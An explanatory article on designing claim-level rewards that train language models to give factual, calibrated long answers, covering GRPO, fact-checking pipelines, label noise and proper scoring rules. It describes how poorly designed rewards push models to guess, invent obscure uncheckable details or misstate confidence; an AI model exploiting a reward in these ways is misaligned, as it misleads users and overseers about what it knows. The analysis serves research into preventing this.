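# Claim-level rewards for training calibrated, factual long-form answers

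## Why answer-level rewards teach guessing, and what a claim-level reward changes

A large language model writes text a fragment of a word at a time, drawing each fragment from probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. Its answers to factual questions are often long, such as a biography, an account of a disease, or the history of a town. A long factual answer is made of claims, which are statements that a reader could check one by one, such as a birth date or the name of a university. Some claims rest on facts that appeared many times in the model's training text. Others are plausible guesses, and the prose doesn't show which are which. A plausible, confident falsehood is usually called a hallucination.

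Some of these errors come from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next word. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, showed that pretraining tends to make a model produce false statements even when the training text contains none. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen a person's birthday often enough can only guess a plausible date. If a fifth of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the paper's lower bound on errors implies that the pretrained model will get roughly a fifth or more of birthdays wrong.

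Later training stages, such as reinforcement learning, should repair this. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring rule gives each answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. An answer-level reward is based on the answer as a whole, while a claim-level reward combines separate assessments of each claim.

### How a reward changes a model

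In each round of training, the model writes several answers, called rollouts, to the same prompt. The rollouts differ because the model samples each word at random. The scoring rule gives each rollout a reward, and the algorithm then makes the better rollouts slightly more likely and the worse ones slightly less likely. Over thousands of rounds, the model learns whatever behavior tended to raise the reward, whether or not the designers intended it.

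Much of the work on factual rewards uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which samples a group of rollouts for each prompt. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines each rollout's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The algorithm then makes the words in rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and the words in those with a negative advantage less probable, in steps of limited size.

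Only comparisons within the group matter. Add ten points to every reward, or double them all, and the advantages stay exactly where they were.

### Why guessing wins under right-or-wrong grading

Suppose a question has one correct answer, and a grader gives 1 point for that answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model's true chance of being correct is p, a guess earns p on average and an abstention earns 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that some guess beats abstaining whatever the test-taker believes about the answer, because some answer always has a positive chance of being right.

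Under GRPO, this arithmetic changes how the model behaves. Suppose eight rollouts answer an obscure question: one guesses correctly, five guess wrongly and two decline to answer. The correct guess earns 1 and the others earn 0, so the average reward is 0.125. GRPO makes the correct guess more likely because its reward is above the average, and it makes the two abstentions less likely, along with the wrong guesses, because their rewards are below it. If every guess in a group is wrong, all eight rewards are 0 and no response becomes more or less likely. Over many such questions, training sometimes reinforces guessing but never abstaining.

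Kalai and colleagues aimed the argument mainly at benchmarks, the public tests developers use to compare and select models. Only one of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and almost never declined. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. Ranking the models by accuracy alone puts o4-mini first, even though it made nearly four times as many errors.

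*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to training. It describes the usual reward as +1 for a correct response and −1 for an incorrect one. The −1 deters guessing only if an abstention scores higher than an error, and the two score the same when an abstention also counts as incorrect.

The remedy is to open one. Give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining, and subtract t/(1 − t) points for an error, where t is a threshold that the designer picks between 0 and 1. The expected reward for answering is then

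p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

Multiplying the expression by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. The model therefore does better to answer when p exceeds t and to abstain otherwise. The penalty for an error is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75, and 9 points at t = 0.9. Setting t = 0 gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

In the group of eight rollouts, a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer lowers the average reward to −1.75. The abstentions score 0, which is now above average, so they gain probability. The one lucky guess is still reinforced most strongly, but the five wrong guesses become less likely.

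A designer can reach the same incentive without negative numbers, by giving 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. This is the first scheme shifted and rescaled, so for a single question GRPO computes identical advantages from either. (Long answers break the equivalence, because nobody has fixed how many abstentions there are to reward.)

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea in human exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, so that a model can adjust to it. GPT-5-mini had declined 63.2% of SimpleQA questions to avoid weak guesses, but it declined only 1.5% when the instructions said that errors carried no penalty. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's.

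A second experiment tested how scoring affects whether a technique for reducing hallucination appears to help. Four frontier models each answered every question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This cut the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer judging by accuracy would have rejected the technique. When each error lost 1 point, the same technique raised the model's score from 0.43 to 0.52.

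Someone has to choose the confidence threshold t, because the arithmetic doesn't determine it. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator, and users rarely say how sure they want an answer to be.

Even a correct incentive doesn't guarantee that training will produce the behaviour it favours. Wu and colleagues used the t/(1 − t) penalty as a reward to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems. They drew t at random for each problem and stated it in the prompt. The trained model's refusals hardly varied with the stated t, and it declined too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. They attribute this to the noise that a constantly changing threshold adds to training. A fixed t avoids that difficulty, but the model then can't adapt its threshold to the user.

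### What changes when the answer is long

A biography has no single probability p of being correct. One way to grade it like a quiz answer is to count the whole text as an error if it contains any falsehood, which is how Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination in their theoretical analysis. This definition suits their proofs but has odd effects as a training reward, as a small example shows.

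Suppose a model is writing a biography of a minor botanist and has five candidate claims, with a 0.98 chance of being right about her profession, 0.9 about her country of birth, 0.7 about her university, 0.5 about the year of her first book and 0.2 about her exact date of birth. A chance of 0.7 means that, among claims for which the model has equally good grounds, seven in ten are true. If the five claims are independent, a biography that includes them all is error-free about 6% of the time. One that gives only her profession is error-free 98% of the time, so a reward for error-free answers would favour a one-sentence biography.

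Rewarding the number of correct details instead encourages guessing again. Each additional claim adds its probability of being correct, p, to the expected count, and there is no penalty if it is wrong. Including even the date of birth, which is wrong four times in five, therefore raises the expected reward. An answer with all five claims has 3.28 correct details on average, compared with 1.88 for an answer with only the two safest.

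Both rewards also lose information. One number for a biography does not identify which sentence was wrong, and GRPO applies one advantage to the entire rollout. If the reward is the share of claims that are true, a biography with four true claims and one false date has a positive advantage when its group averages three out of five. GRPO then makes all of its words more probable, including the false date. Over a long enough run this averages out, because biographies with the false date score a little worse than similar ones without it, but that difference is small compared with everything else that varies between biographies.

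Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, ran into the same problem when they tried to reward a model for attaching accurate confidence levels to its claims. Differences in which claims the rollouts contained obscured any difference in how accurate the confidence levels were.

A claim-level reward begins by giving every claim its own label z, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. In practice the label comes from a checker, an automatic pipeline that extracts the claims, looks for evidence and marks each one as supported or not. The scoring rule can then charge the false date to the false date. (Whether the charge lands on those particular words or on the whole rollout depends on how the trainer passes the scores to the algorithm.)

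A model writing a long answer also chooses which questions to answer. On a quiz, someone else sets the questions, so a skipped one leaves a visible blank. But if the model leaves the botanist's university out of a biography, the checker has nothing to label. A claim-level reward therefore affects both which claims the model makes and how often they are true.

The inclusion threshold, which describes the second effect, is the probability of being true above which making a claim raises the expected reward. If a biography's reward is the sum of its claims' scores, and each true claim earns 1 point, each false one loses t/(1 − t) points and each omitted one scores 0, then the quiz calculation applies to every claim separately and the inclusion threshold is t. With t = 0.75, a claim that has probability p of being true adds p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, to the expected reward.

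| Candidate claim | p | Expected reward, no penalty | Expected reward, t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profession | 0.98 | +0.98 | +0.92 |
| Country of birth | 0.9 | +0.90 | +0.60 |
| University | 0.7 | +0.70 | −0.20 |
| Year of first book | 0.5 | +0.50 | −1.00 |
| Exact date of birth | 0.2 | +0.20 | −2.20 |

The penalty leaves the first two claims in the biography and removes the other three. The shorter biography earns 1.52 on average, while the full one would earn −1.88. The shorter version averages 0.12 false claims instead of 1.72, but it also loses an average of 1.4 true ones. Half of that loss comes from dropping the university claim, which was more likely true than false.

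Other formulas can set the same threshold without stating it. Liu and Wang's reward for factual accuracy gives each claim its label minus a constant, z − 0.6, because without the subtraction the model could collect reward by producing many doubtful claims. A true claim earns 0.4 and a false one loses 0.6, so an error loses 1.5 times what a correct claim earns. That ratio equals t/(1 − t) at t = 0.6, so the inclusion threshold is 0.6 and the answer keeps the claim about the botanist's university.

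These thresholds stay fixed because the reward is a sum over claims. With a reward that divides by the number of claims, such as the share of claims that are true, whether one claim is worth making depends on the others.

### Measuring whether confidence fits the facts

A threshold is useful only if the model's behaviour tracks p, which can't be observed directly. Researchers therefore have the model state its confidence c in each claim, as a probability in numbers or words, and compare c with the labels to measure calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches how often claims given that confidence are true. About 70% of claims marked 0.7 should be true, just as it should rain on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance. Discrimination is how well the confidence separates true claims from false ones.

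Three measures recur in the literature.

- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts the claims into bins by stated confidence. In each bin it takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of claims that are true, then averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. Zero is perfect.
- **The Brier score** is the average of (c − z)², the squared distance between confidence and label. Lower is better, and a model that always states 0.5 scores 0.25. It responds to calibration and discrimination together. It is also one of the proper scoring rules, scores whose expected value is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability.
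- **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim carries a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than a coin.

The botanist's biography shows how much these can differ. Suppose there are a hundred biographies, each with five claims that have the same chances of being true as the botanist's five, and 328 of the 500 claims are true. One model states the true chance for each claim. Another gives every claim a confidence of 0.656, the average accuracy. A third ranks the claims correctly but gives them all confidences between 0.95 and 0.99.

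| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of each claim | 0 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 0.656 for every claim | 0 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.85 |

The second model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence numbers are useless for telling claims apart. A reader who keeps only claims marked above 0.75 is left with none, and one who accepts claims marked 0.6 or higher keeps them all, including the date of birth. The third model's numbers are far too high, but they rank the claims correctly, so a cutoff within their narrow range would still sort the claims well. Even the first model has an AUROC below 1, because a claim with a 0.5 chance of being true will be false half the time, however accurately the model marks it.

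None of this measures how many falsehoods the answer contains. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always gives 0% confidence has no calibration error if it is always wrong, and the largest possible error if it is always right. Any report of calibration therefore needs to include accuracy.

Liu and Wang give most weight to AUROC because, they argue, a model can look good on ECE and the Brier score by predicting the average. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, in several stages that dealt with confidence and accuracy separately. On FactBench, a collection of factual prompts, AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.667. On biographies, training made the claims more accurate but did not make the model's confidence any better at picking out the false ones. The share of supported claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, while ECE worsened from 0.124 to 0.189 and AUROC slipped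 from 0.691 to 0.676. (They computed the untrained model's confidence from its word probabilities, so the comparison is not exact.) They attribute the untrained model's better calibration to uniformly low confidence in a domain where it was usually wrong. That may explain its better ECE but not its AUROC, since uniform confidence would have scored 0.5.

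## How claims are extracted, checked and labelled

The label z in a claim-level reward records whether the checker found evidence for a claim, which can differ from whether the claim is true. Training therefore pushes the model toward claims that pass the check. Most of those claims are true, but the checker also passes some false claims and rejects some true ones, and no reward formula can reveal these errors.

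Song, Kim and Iyyer built the checker VeriScore for many kinds of long answers (*VERISCORE*, 2024), and researchers still rely on it. For example, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the underlying language model.

### One sentence through the checker

Suppose the minor botanist is Hedda Brandt, and her biography includes this sentence: "She studied at Uppsala and in 1871 published her first book, a delightful guide to the mosses of Gotland."

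VeriScore works through an answer one sentence at a time. It gives a language model the sentence, up to three sentences before it and one after it, and the user's question if there was one. The model lists the claims in the sentence and rewrites each so that it makes sense on its own. A plausible list here is:

- Hedda Brandt studied at Uppsala University.
- Hedda Brandt published her first book in 1871.
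- Hedda Brandt's first book was a guide to the mosses of Gotland.

The model uses the surrounding text to replace "she" with a name, because a search would be useless without one. VeriScore keeps only verifiable claims, which Song and colleagues define as describing a single event or state, with the details of time and place that identify it. This excludes opinions (such as "delightful"), advice and fiction. The filter seems to work, since VeriScore found 2.31 claims per sentence when GPT-4 continued passages from nonfiction books, compared with 0.03 in short stories GPT-4 wrote.

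Next, VeriScore sends each claim to Google as a search query and keeps up to ten results. It uses each result's title, link and snippet, but doesn't open the page.

A second language model then compares the claim with those results. A claim counts as supported only if the evidence backs every part of it, and as contradicted if the evidence conflicts with any part. Otherwise it is inconclusive, because the results either don't cover some part of the claim or conflict with each other about it. Suppose a list of Uppsala graduates includes Brandt, a library catalog dates her first book to 1874, and no result mentions Gotland. Then the claim about her university is supported, the claim about the year is contradicted, and the claim about the mosses is inconclusive.

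VeriScore gives the first claim z = 1 and the other two z = 0. Song and colleagues merged contradicted and inconclusive claims because contradictions are rare. Human annotators compared 320 claims with their search results and judged 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. A label of 0 therefore usually means that the search results neither supported nor contradicted the claim.

If inconclusive claims were left unscored, precision on those 320 claims would rise from 55% to 95%, and a model could invent details without penalty as long as they were too obscure to refute with a web search.

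Two earlier checkers worked in the same three stages. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) was made for biographies, which it splits into short statements with one piece of information each. It extracts everything, including opinions, and leaves pronouns unresolved, so a claim can begin with "His notable film credits". SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) added a step that rewrites vague references and another that discards irrelevant claims. Song et al. found that the discarding step also removed claims worth checking.

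Song and colleagues also asked three people to compare the claim lists that SAFE and VeriScore extracted from the same texts. The annotators preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgments. The comparison wasn't quite fair to SAFE, because the researchers left out its relevance step to save time and money. That step might have removed some of the claims the annotators disliked.

### How much goes into one claim

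The extractor also determines where one claim ends and the next begins, which affects the reward. SAFE split a statement about Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. A reward that adds up claims would count much the same fact four times.

VeriScore tends to keep details together. Song and colleagues treat "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." as one claim with three parts, all of which need support. Combining details makes a claim less likely to be true. If the model has a 0.5 chance of being right about the year of Brandt's first book and a 0.9 chance about its subject, and the two are independent, a claim that states both has a 0.45 chance of being true.

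Some claims can't be divided. Song and colleagues give the example of the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as a martial artist. A checker could confirm both the victory and the reputation without showing that one solidified the other. Such claims are more common outside biographies. Claims there are also longer, averaging 12 words in GPT-4's answers to everyday questions, compared with 7 in FActScore's biographies.

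An alternative is to grade whole sentences. In *LOVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) train a model to give its confidence from 0 to 10 after every sentence. A judge scores the sentence's factuality on the same scale, and both numbers are divided by 10. Zhang and colleagues chose sentences because they need no separate extraction step and are easier for readers to interpret.

When a sentence gets a graded label, the model's confidence is a prediction of the grade rather than the probability that the whole sentence is true. Suppose a sentence gives only Brandt's university, which has a 0.7 chance of being right, and the year of her first book, which has a 0.5 chance. If the judge grades the sentence by the share of its details that are right, the expected grade is 0.6. The chance that the whole sentence is true is only 0.35, assuming the two details are independent. A model trained to predict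 the grade should therefore state 0.6, which doesn't show the reader which detail is more doubtful. A yes-or-no label on each claim would teach it to state 0.7 and 0.5 separately.

A sentence that is certain to be half right also has the same expected grade as one that is equally likely to be entirely right or entirely wrong. Zhang and colleagues measure discrimination with Spearman correlation instead of AUROC, because AUROC requires yes-or-no labels. Spearman correlation measures how closely the order of the confidences matches the order of the grades.

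### The cost of checking during training

*VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that VeriScore takes about 100 seconds to score an average answer, which has 14 sentences and 23 claims. Scoring that answer requires 60 calls: 14 to the extraction model, 23 to search and 23 to the verification model.

Checking speed matters more in reinforcement learning than in testing a finished model, because the checker has to score every rollout before the model can learn from it. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) lists one training run from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) as using about 4,000 prompts with four rollouts each. Checking those 16,000 answers with the original VeriScore would take 960,000 calls, and more than 18 days if the answers were checked one at a time. Running many checks in parallel takes less time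 but doesn't reduce the number of calls. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes existing checkers as too slow for this purpose and uses a more scalable version of VeriScore.

Checking claims with commercial models is also expensive. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 on 400 answers, or about $2.60 each. At that 2024 price, checking the same 16,000 answers would cost more than $41,000. They therefore trained two small open models to extract and verify claims.

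Rajendhran and colleagues trained one model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, to extract and check claims in a single pass. Their checker, VeriFastScore, searches for evidence for each sentence instead of each claim, then reads the answer and all the evidence together and writes a list of labelled claims. Average time per answer fell from 104 seconds to 23. The paper reports a 6.6-fold speedup, but the ratio of these averages is about 4.5. VeriFastScore's scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80 across answers and 0.94 across the averages of 12 language models.

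Those correlations are more relevant to a benchmark than to a claim-level reward, which uses the individual labels. Of the claims that VeriScore extracted, VeriFastScore gave 66% the same label and 17.6% the opposite one, and missed 15%. Rajendhran and colleagues consider VeriFastScore less suitable for training because it has to write out the whole list of claims before it returns a score. A version that produced only the score was less accurate.

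Another solution is to search before reinforcement learning begins. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, sampled eight answers per question from the original model, extracted the claims and checked them against a local copy of Wikipedia. They then trained a small truthfulness model on the results. During reinforcement learning, this model scores each claim between 0 and 1 without searching, although another model must still extract the claims.

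That score is a guess about what a search would have found. Li and colleagues trained the truthfulness model only on claims that Wikipedia supported or refuted, and left out those with too little evidence either way. Its scores for obscure claims therefore depend on what it learned from better-documented ones.

Zhang and colleagues avoid live searches by choosing questions that already come with evidence. Their training set covers thousands of people, places and other subjects that users had asked chatbots about, and includes the top ten Google results for each. Labels from GPT-4o would have cost too much, so the judge is a frozen copy of the model, one that training doesn't change. In a check on 312 sentences, GPT-4o's grades had a correlation of 0.88 with the average of two human annotators. The check didn't test the frozen copy, which is a much smaller model.

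Indirect evidence suggests that the copy is good enough. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on pairs of better and worse responses prepared in advance. When they used the frozen copy's labels instead of GPT-4o's, the results were slightly worse but still beat the strongest earlier method. However, the copy starts with the same factual errors as the model it grades, so it may accept a falsehood that both have learned if the evidence doesn't address it.

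In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-support agent with a reward that checks each claim against the help documents and customer records the agent retrieved during the conversation. A correct guess therefore counts as unsupported if the agent never looked up the fact.

### How reliable the labels are

Amatya and colleagues audited VeriScore by hand. Two of them independently labeled the same 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. The claims came from the answers of six models, and VeriScore had accepted about as many of them as it had rejected. The annotators judged each claim from the search results alone. They agreed on 78% of the claims that both labeled, which suggests that the task isn't easy for people either. They also agreed that 24 of the 300 weren't really claims.

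On the 203 claims where the annotators gave the same label, VeriScore matched them 84% of the time. The evidence supported 97% of the claims it accepted, but only 65% of its rejections were correct.

For training, it is useful to know how often VeriScore accepts supported claims. The three percentages imply that it accepted about 60% of the 203 claims, including about 81% of those the annotators found supported and 7% of the rest. The rate for supported claims is probably lower in real biographies. VeriScore accepts only 12 of the 27.6 claims in the untrained model's average biography, and if its verdicts are as reliable there as in the audit, it accepts about 68% of the claims that the evidence supports.

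Even these figures overstate the labels' accuracy, because the audit checked whether search results supported each claim, not whether the claim was true. If a claim is true but the search results don't mention it, the annotators and VeriScore both mark it unsupported, and the audit counts the label as correct. Song and colleagues found a similar case in a GPT-4o answer, which claimed that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. An extensive search found no evidence for or against it.

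The share of claims that lack support can be much larger than the share that are wrong. Stoianov and colleagues checked 8,680 claims from human support operators against the documents and records available to their agent, and about a quarter lacked full support. Yet a manual review suggested that the operators were wrong in at most about 5% of the examples inspected. Often the operators had seen customer records that the agent couldn't see. In a test on 100 examples, the automatic checker caught 90% of the real gaps in the evidence, but a third of its warnings were false alarms. The developers had tuned it this way because they preferred false alarms to missed gaps.

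The source used to check claims can affect measured precision more than the choice of model does. Amatya and colleagues rechecked biography claims that VeriScore had checked against the web, using the same verifier but each person's Wikipedia article as the source. The untrained model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%, and other models that wrote full biographies also lost about 20 points. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported. The biographies were just as accurate, but a model trained on the Wikipedia labels would have received far more penalties for the same text.

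Extraction is unstable too. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical claim lists for fewer than half of them. If one run finds four supported claims out of five, and the next splits a supported claim in two, precision rises from 80% to 83% even though the answer is the same. GRPO treats this chance difference as a difference in quality. Some lists also contain duplicates. In one biography, VeriScore counted "a community leader" and "an community leader" as separate claims about the same woman and marked both as supported.

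### What label errors do to confidence

Suppose a checker accepts true claims with probability 0.8 and false ones with probability 0.05, close to the rates in the audit. A claim with probability p of being true then passes with probability

0.8p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.75p.

When a model is justifiably 90% sure of a claim (p = 0.9), the checker accepts the claim with probability 0.725. The score depends on the checker's verdict, so a proper scoring rule trains the model to predict that verdict and state 0.725 instead of 0.9.

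| Candidate claim | p | Confidence that earns the most |
|---|---|---|
| Profession | 0.98 | 0.785 |
| Country of birth | 0.9 | 0.725 |
| University | 0.7 | 0.575 |
| Year of first book | 0.5 | 0.425 |
| Exact date of birth | 0.2 | 0.20 |

No claim can receive a confidence above 0.8, however certain it is. If researchers test the trained model with the same checker, the model's calibration will look perfect. Its expected calibration error against the truth is 0.11 on these five claims, because the model is underconfident about every claim except the date of birth.

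The same errors raise the inclusion threshold. Under Liu and Wang's reward of z − 0.6, a claim's chance of acceptance must be above 0.6, which now requires p to be above 0.73 instead of 0.6. Including the claim about Brandt's university, at 0.7, would therefore lower the expected reward. A stricter reward of z − 0.8 would teach the model to leave out every claim, including facts it knows for certain.

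The distortion would be fairly easy to correct if the two acceptance rates did not vary from claim to claim. It would keep the claims in the right order, so it would not lower AUROC against the truth, and a developer could recover p by subtracting 0.05 from the stated confidence and dividing by 0.75. To estimate the rates, the developer would need people to research whether each claim is true, instead of judging only the search results.

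But these rates vary between claims because some facts are better documented than others. Suppose the checker accepts 95% of true claims about a famous scientist and 40% of true claims about Hedda Brandt, and 5% of false claims about either. For claims with p = 0.9, the model learns to state a confidence of 0.86 for the scientist and 0.365 for Brandt. It would even state a higher confidence, 0.50, for a claim about the scientist that is only 50% likely to be true. No single correction fixes this, since the right adjustment depends on how well the web covers each subject. With a reward of z − 0.6, the model does best to omit every claim about Brandt, because the checker accepts even a claim that is certain to be true only 40% of the time.

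## Scoring a stated confidence so that honesty pays

Once the checker has labelled a claim, the reward can also score the confidence that the model attached to it. The score depends on two numbers, the stated confidence c and the label z. A good formula lets the model earn the most, on average, by stating its true chance p. To test a formula, hold the claim fixed and find the c with the highest expected score. (The derivations below treat the labels as correct. With an unreliable checker, p becomes the chance that the checker accepts the claim.)

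### A plausible reward that fails

A natural first idea is to reward the model for being close to the label, with a score of 1 − |c − z|. A true claim then earns c and a false one earns 1 − c. At a confidence of 0.9, the model earns 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. That seems fair, but the expected score is

pc + (1 − p)(1 − c) = (1 − p) + c(2p − 1).

For any one claim, this average reward is linear in c, so it is highest at c = 0 or c = 1. The model earns the most by stating 1 when p is above 0.5 and by stating 0 when p is below 0.5. The claim about Hedda Brandt's university has a 0.7 chance of being right. Stating 0.7 earns 0.58 on average, while stating 1 earns 0.70.

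The model would learn to state 1 for Brandt's profession, country of birth and university, and 0 for her exact date of birth. The year of her first book has a 0.5 probability of being correct, so any stated confidence would earn the same reward on average. A reader couldn't tell that the university is much less certain than the profession.

In *Properization*, Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) use this score as an example of one that rewards misreporting. They show that if a forecaster always gives the report with the best expected score, the score reduces to a much cruder one that only checks whether the event fell on the predicted side of 0.5.

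### Two scores that reward the truth

A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general theory. Training needs a strictly proper rule. A rule that gives 1 point when the stated confidence is on the correct side of 0.5 is proper, but if a claim has a 0.7 probability of being true, the model gets the same expected score for stating 0.51, 0.7 or 0.99, so it has no incentive to state 0.7.

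The Brier score and the log score are both strictly proper. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces them to papers by Brier in 1950 and Good in 1952.

For one claim, the Brier loss is (1 − c)² if the claim is true and c² if it is false. The expected loss is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on c, and the first is zero only when c = p. Because the error is squared, each further increase in c lowers the penalty by less if the claim is true and raises it by more if the claim is false. On average, these two effects balance at c = p.

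The log score is ln c for a true claim and ln(1 − c) for a false one. Both are negative or zero, and higher is better. The expected score is

p ln c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c),

and its slope is p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c). The slope is positive when c is below p, zero at p and negative above it, so the expected score has a single peak at c = p.

For the claim about Brandt's university, with p = 0.7, the three formulas give:

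| Stated confidence | Expected 1 − \|c − z\| (higher is better) | Expected Brier loss (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.580 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.660 | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.696 | 0.29 | −1.39 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.30 | −∞ |

The expected Brier loss changes very little near the true probability. If a claim has a 0.7 chance of being true, stating 0.8 instead of 0.7 raises the expected loss by only 0.01. The label of a single claim has a much larger effect, since at a stated confidence of 0.7 the loss is 0.09 if the claim turns out true and 0.49 if it turns out false. A model can therefore learn the right confidence only from many claims of similar difficulty.

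### Confident errors and clipping

The Brier and log scores have the same best report but penalize other reports differently. If the model states 0.9 for a claim that turns out false, the Brier loss is 0.81 and the log score is −2.3. At 0.99, they are 0.98 and −4.6. The Brier loss can never exceed 1, but the log score drops by another 2.3 with each extra nine, to −6.9 at 0.999, and is minus infinity if the model states complete certainty in a false claim.

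The two rules also differ in how they penalize errors of the same size. Suppose the model assigns a confidence of 0.59 to a claim with p = 0.5, and 0.99 to a claim with p = 0.9. Both are too high by 0.09, and each error adds 0.0081 to the expected Brier loss. The expected log loss rises by 0.016 for the first claim and by 0.144 for the second, about nine times as much. A reader who trusts the 0.99 would expect 1 such claim in 100 to be false, when the true figure is 1 in 10.

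The theory allows a score of minus infinity, but training can't use one. Under GRPO, a single infinitely bad rollout would leave its group without a meaningful average. Developers therefore clip the confidence, treating anything below a small number ε as ε and anything above 1 − ε as 1 − ε. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) set ε to 0.001, which limits the worst score to −6.9. The model then gets no extra reward for distinguishing 0.9995 from 1, but they argue that this hardly matters when ε is small.

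The choice of ε matters more when the model can only state whole numbers from 0 to 10, as in Zhang and colleagues' work. With no step between 9 and 10, the scoring rule determines how high p must be for a 10 to have the better expected score. Under the Brier score, p must be above 0.95. Under the log score with ε at 0.001, it must be above about 0.978. Zhang and colleagues clip at one in a million, which raises the threshold for a plain log score to about 0.991. For Brandt's profession, with p at 0.98, the better answer is a 10 under the first two scores and a 9 under the third.

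### A first test on short answers

Bani-Harouni and colleagues used the clipped log score to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA. In each round, the model wrote an answer and the trainers froze the answer. The model then stated a confidence from 0 to 10 in a separate step, and the trainers rewarded only the confidence. This matches the theory closely, because the model can't improve its score by changing the answer.

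Before training, the model stated a confidence of 8 or higher for most answers, although only 63% of its answers were correct. Training cut its expected calibration error from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.586 to 0.859. Accuracy stayed at 63%, as the design intended. A separate classifier using the model's internal activations was about as well calibrated (0.019) but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.817). The activations evidently held information about correctness that the model's stated confidence didn't reflect before training.

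In a second experiment, which comes closer to long answers, Bani-Harouni and colleagues used questions with several correct answers. The model listed as many as it could and gave a confidence for each. Only about a quarter of the listed answers were correct. Calibration error fell from 0.532 to 0.082, but AUROC rose only from 0.605 to 0.695. The model seems to have learned to be less confident overall more easily than it learned which answers to doubt.

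The trivia-trained model also kept some of its skill on unfamiliar material. On medical exam questions, AUROC rose from 0.508, barely better than chance, to 0.665, and calibration error fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On commonsense questions, AUROC rose less, from 0.543 to 0.639, and calibration error did not improve (0.282 before, 0.293 after).

### Which readers a scoring rule serves

Both scores are strictly proper, so that property can't settle which one to use. Wu and colleagues offer a more practical way to choose by deriving scoring rules from the t/(1 − t) penalty for wrong answers. Stating a random threshold t in each prompt had failed because the model barely responded to it. In their second design, the model states a confidence c without needing to know t, and a reader with threshold t sees the answer only if c is at least t. The reward is the average result over all possible readers.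 Wu and colleagues derived this for whole answers, but the calculation is the same for a single claim.

The penalty t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1, so they first rescale it. For a reader with threshold t, a shown claim earns 1 if it is true and −1 if it is false, and a hidden claim earns 2t − 1. Showing the claim earns 2p − 1 on average, which beats hiding it exactly when p is above t, as before.

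Now suppose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A confidence of c shows the claim to a share c of readers. The remaining readers, with thresholds from c to 1, contribute the average of 2t − 1 over that range times their share, which is c − c². The reward is therefore

- c + (c − c²) = 2c − c² if the claim is true
- −c + (c − c²) = −c² if it is false.

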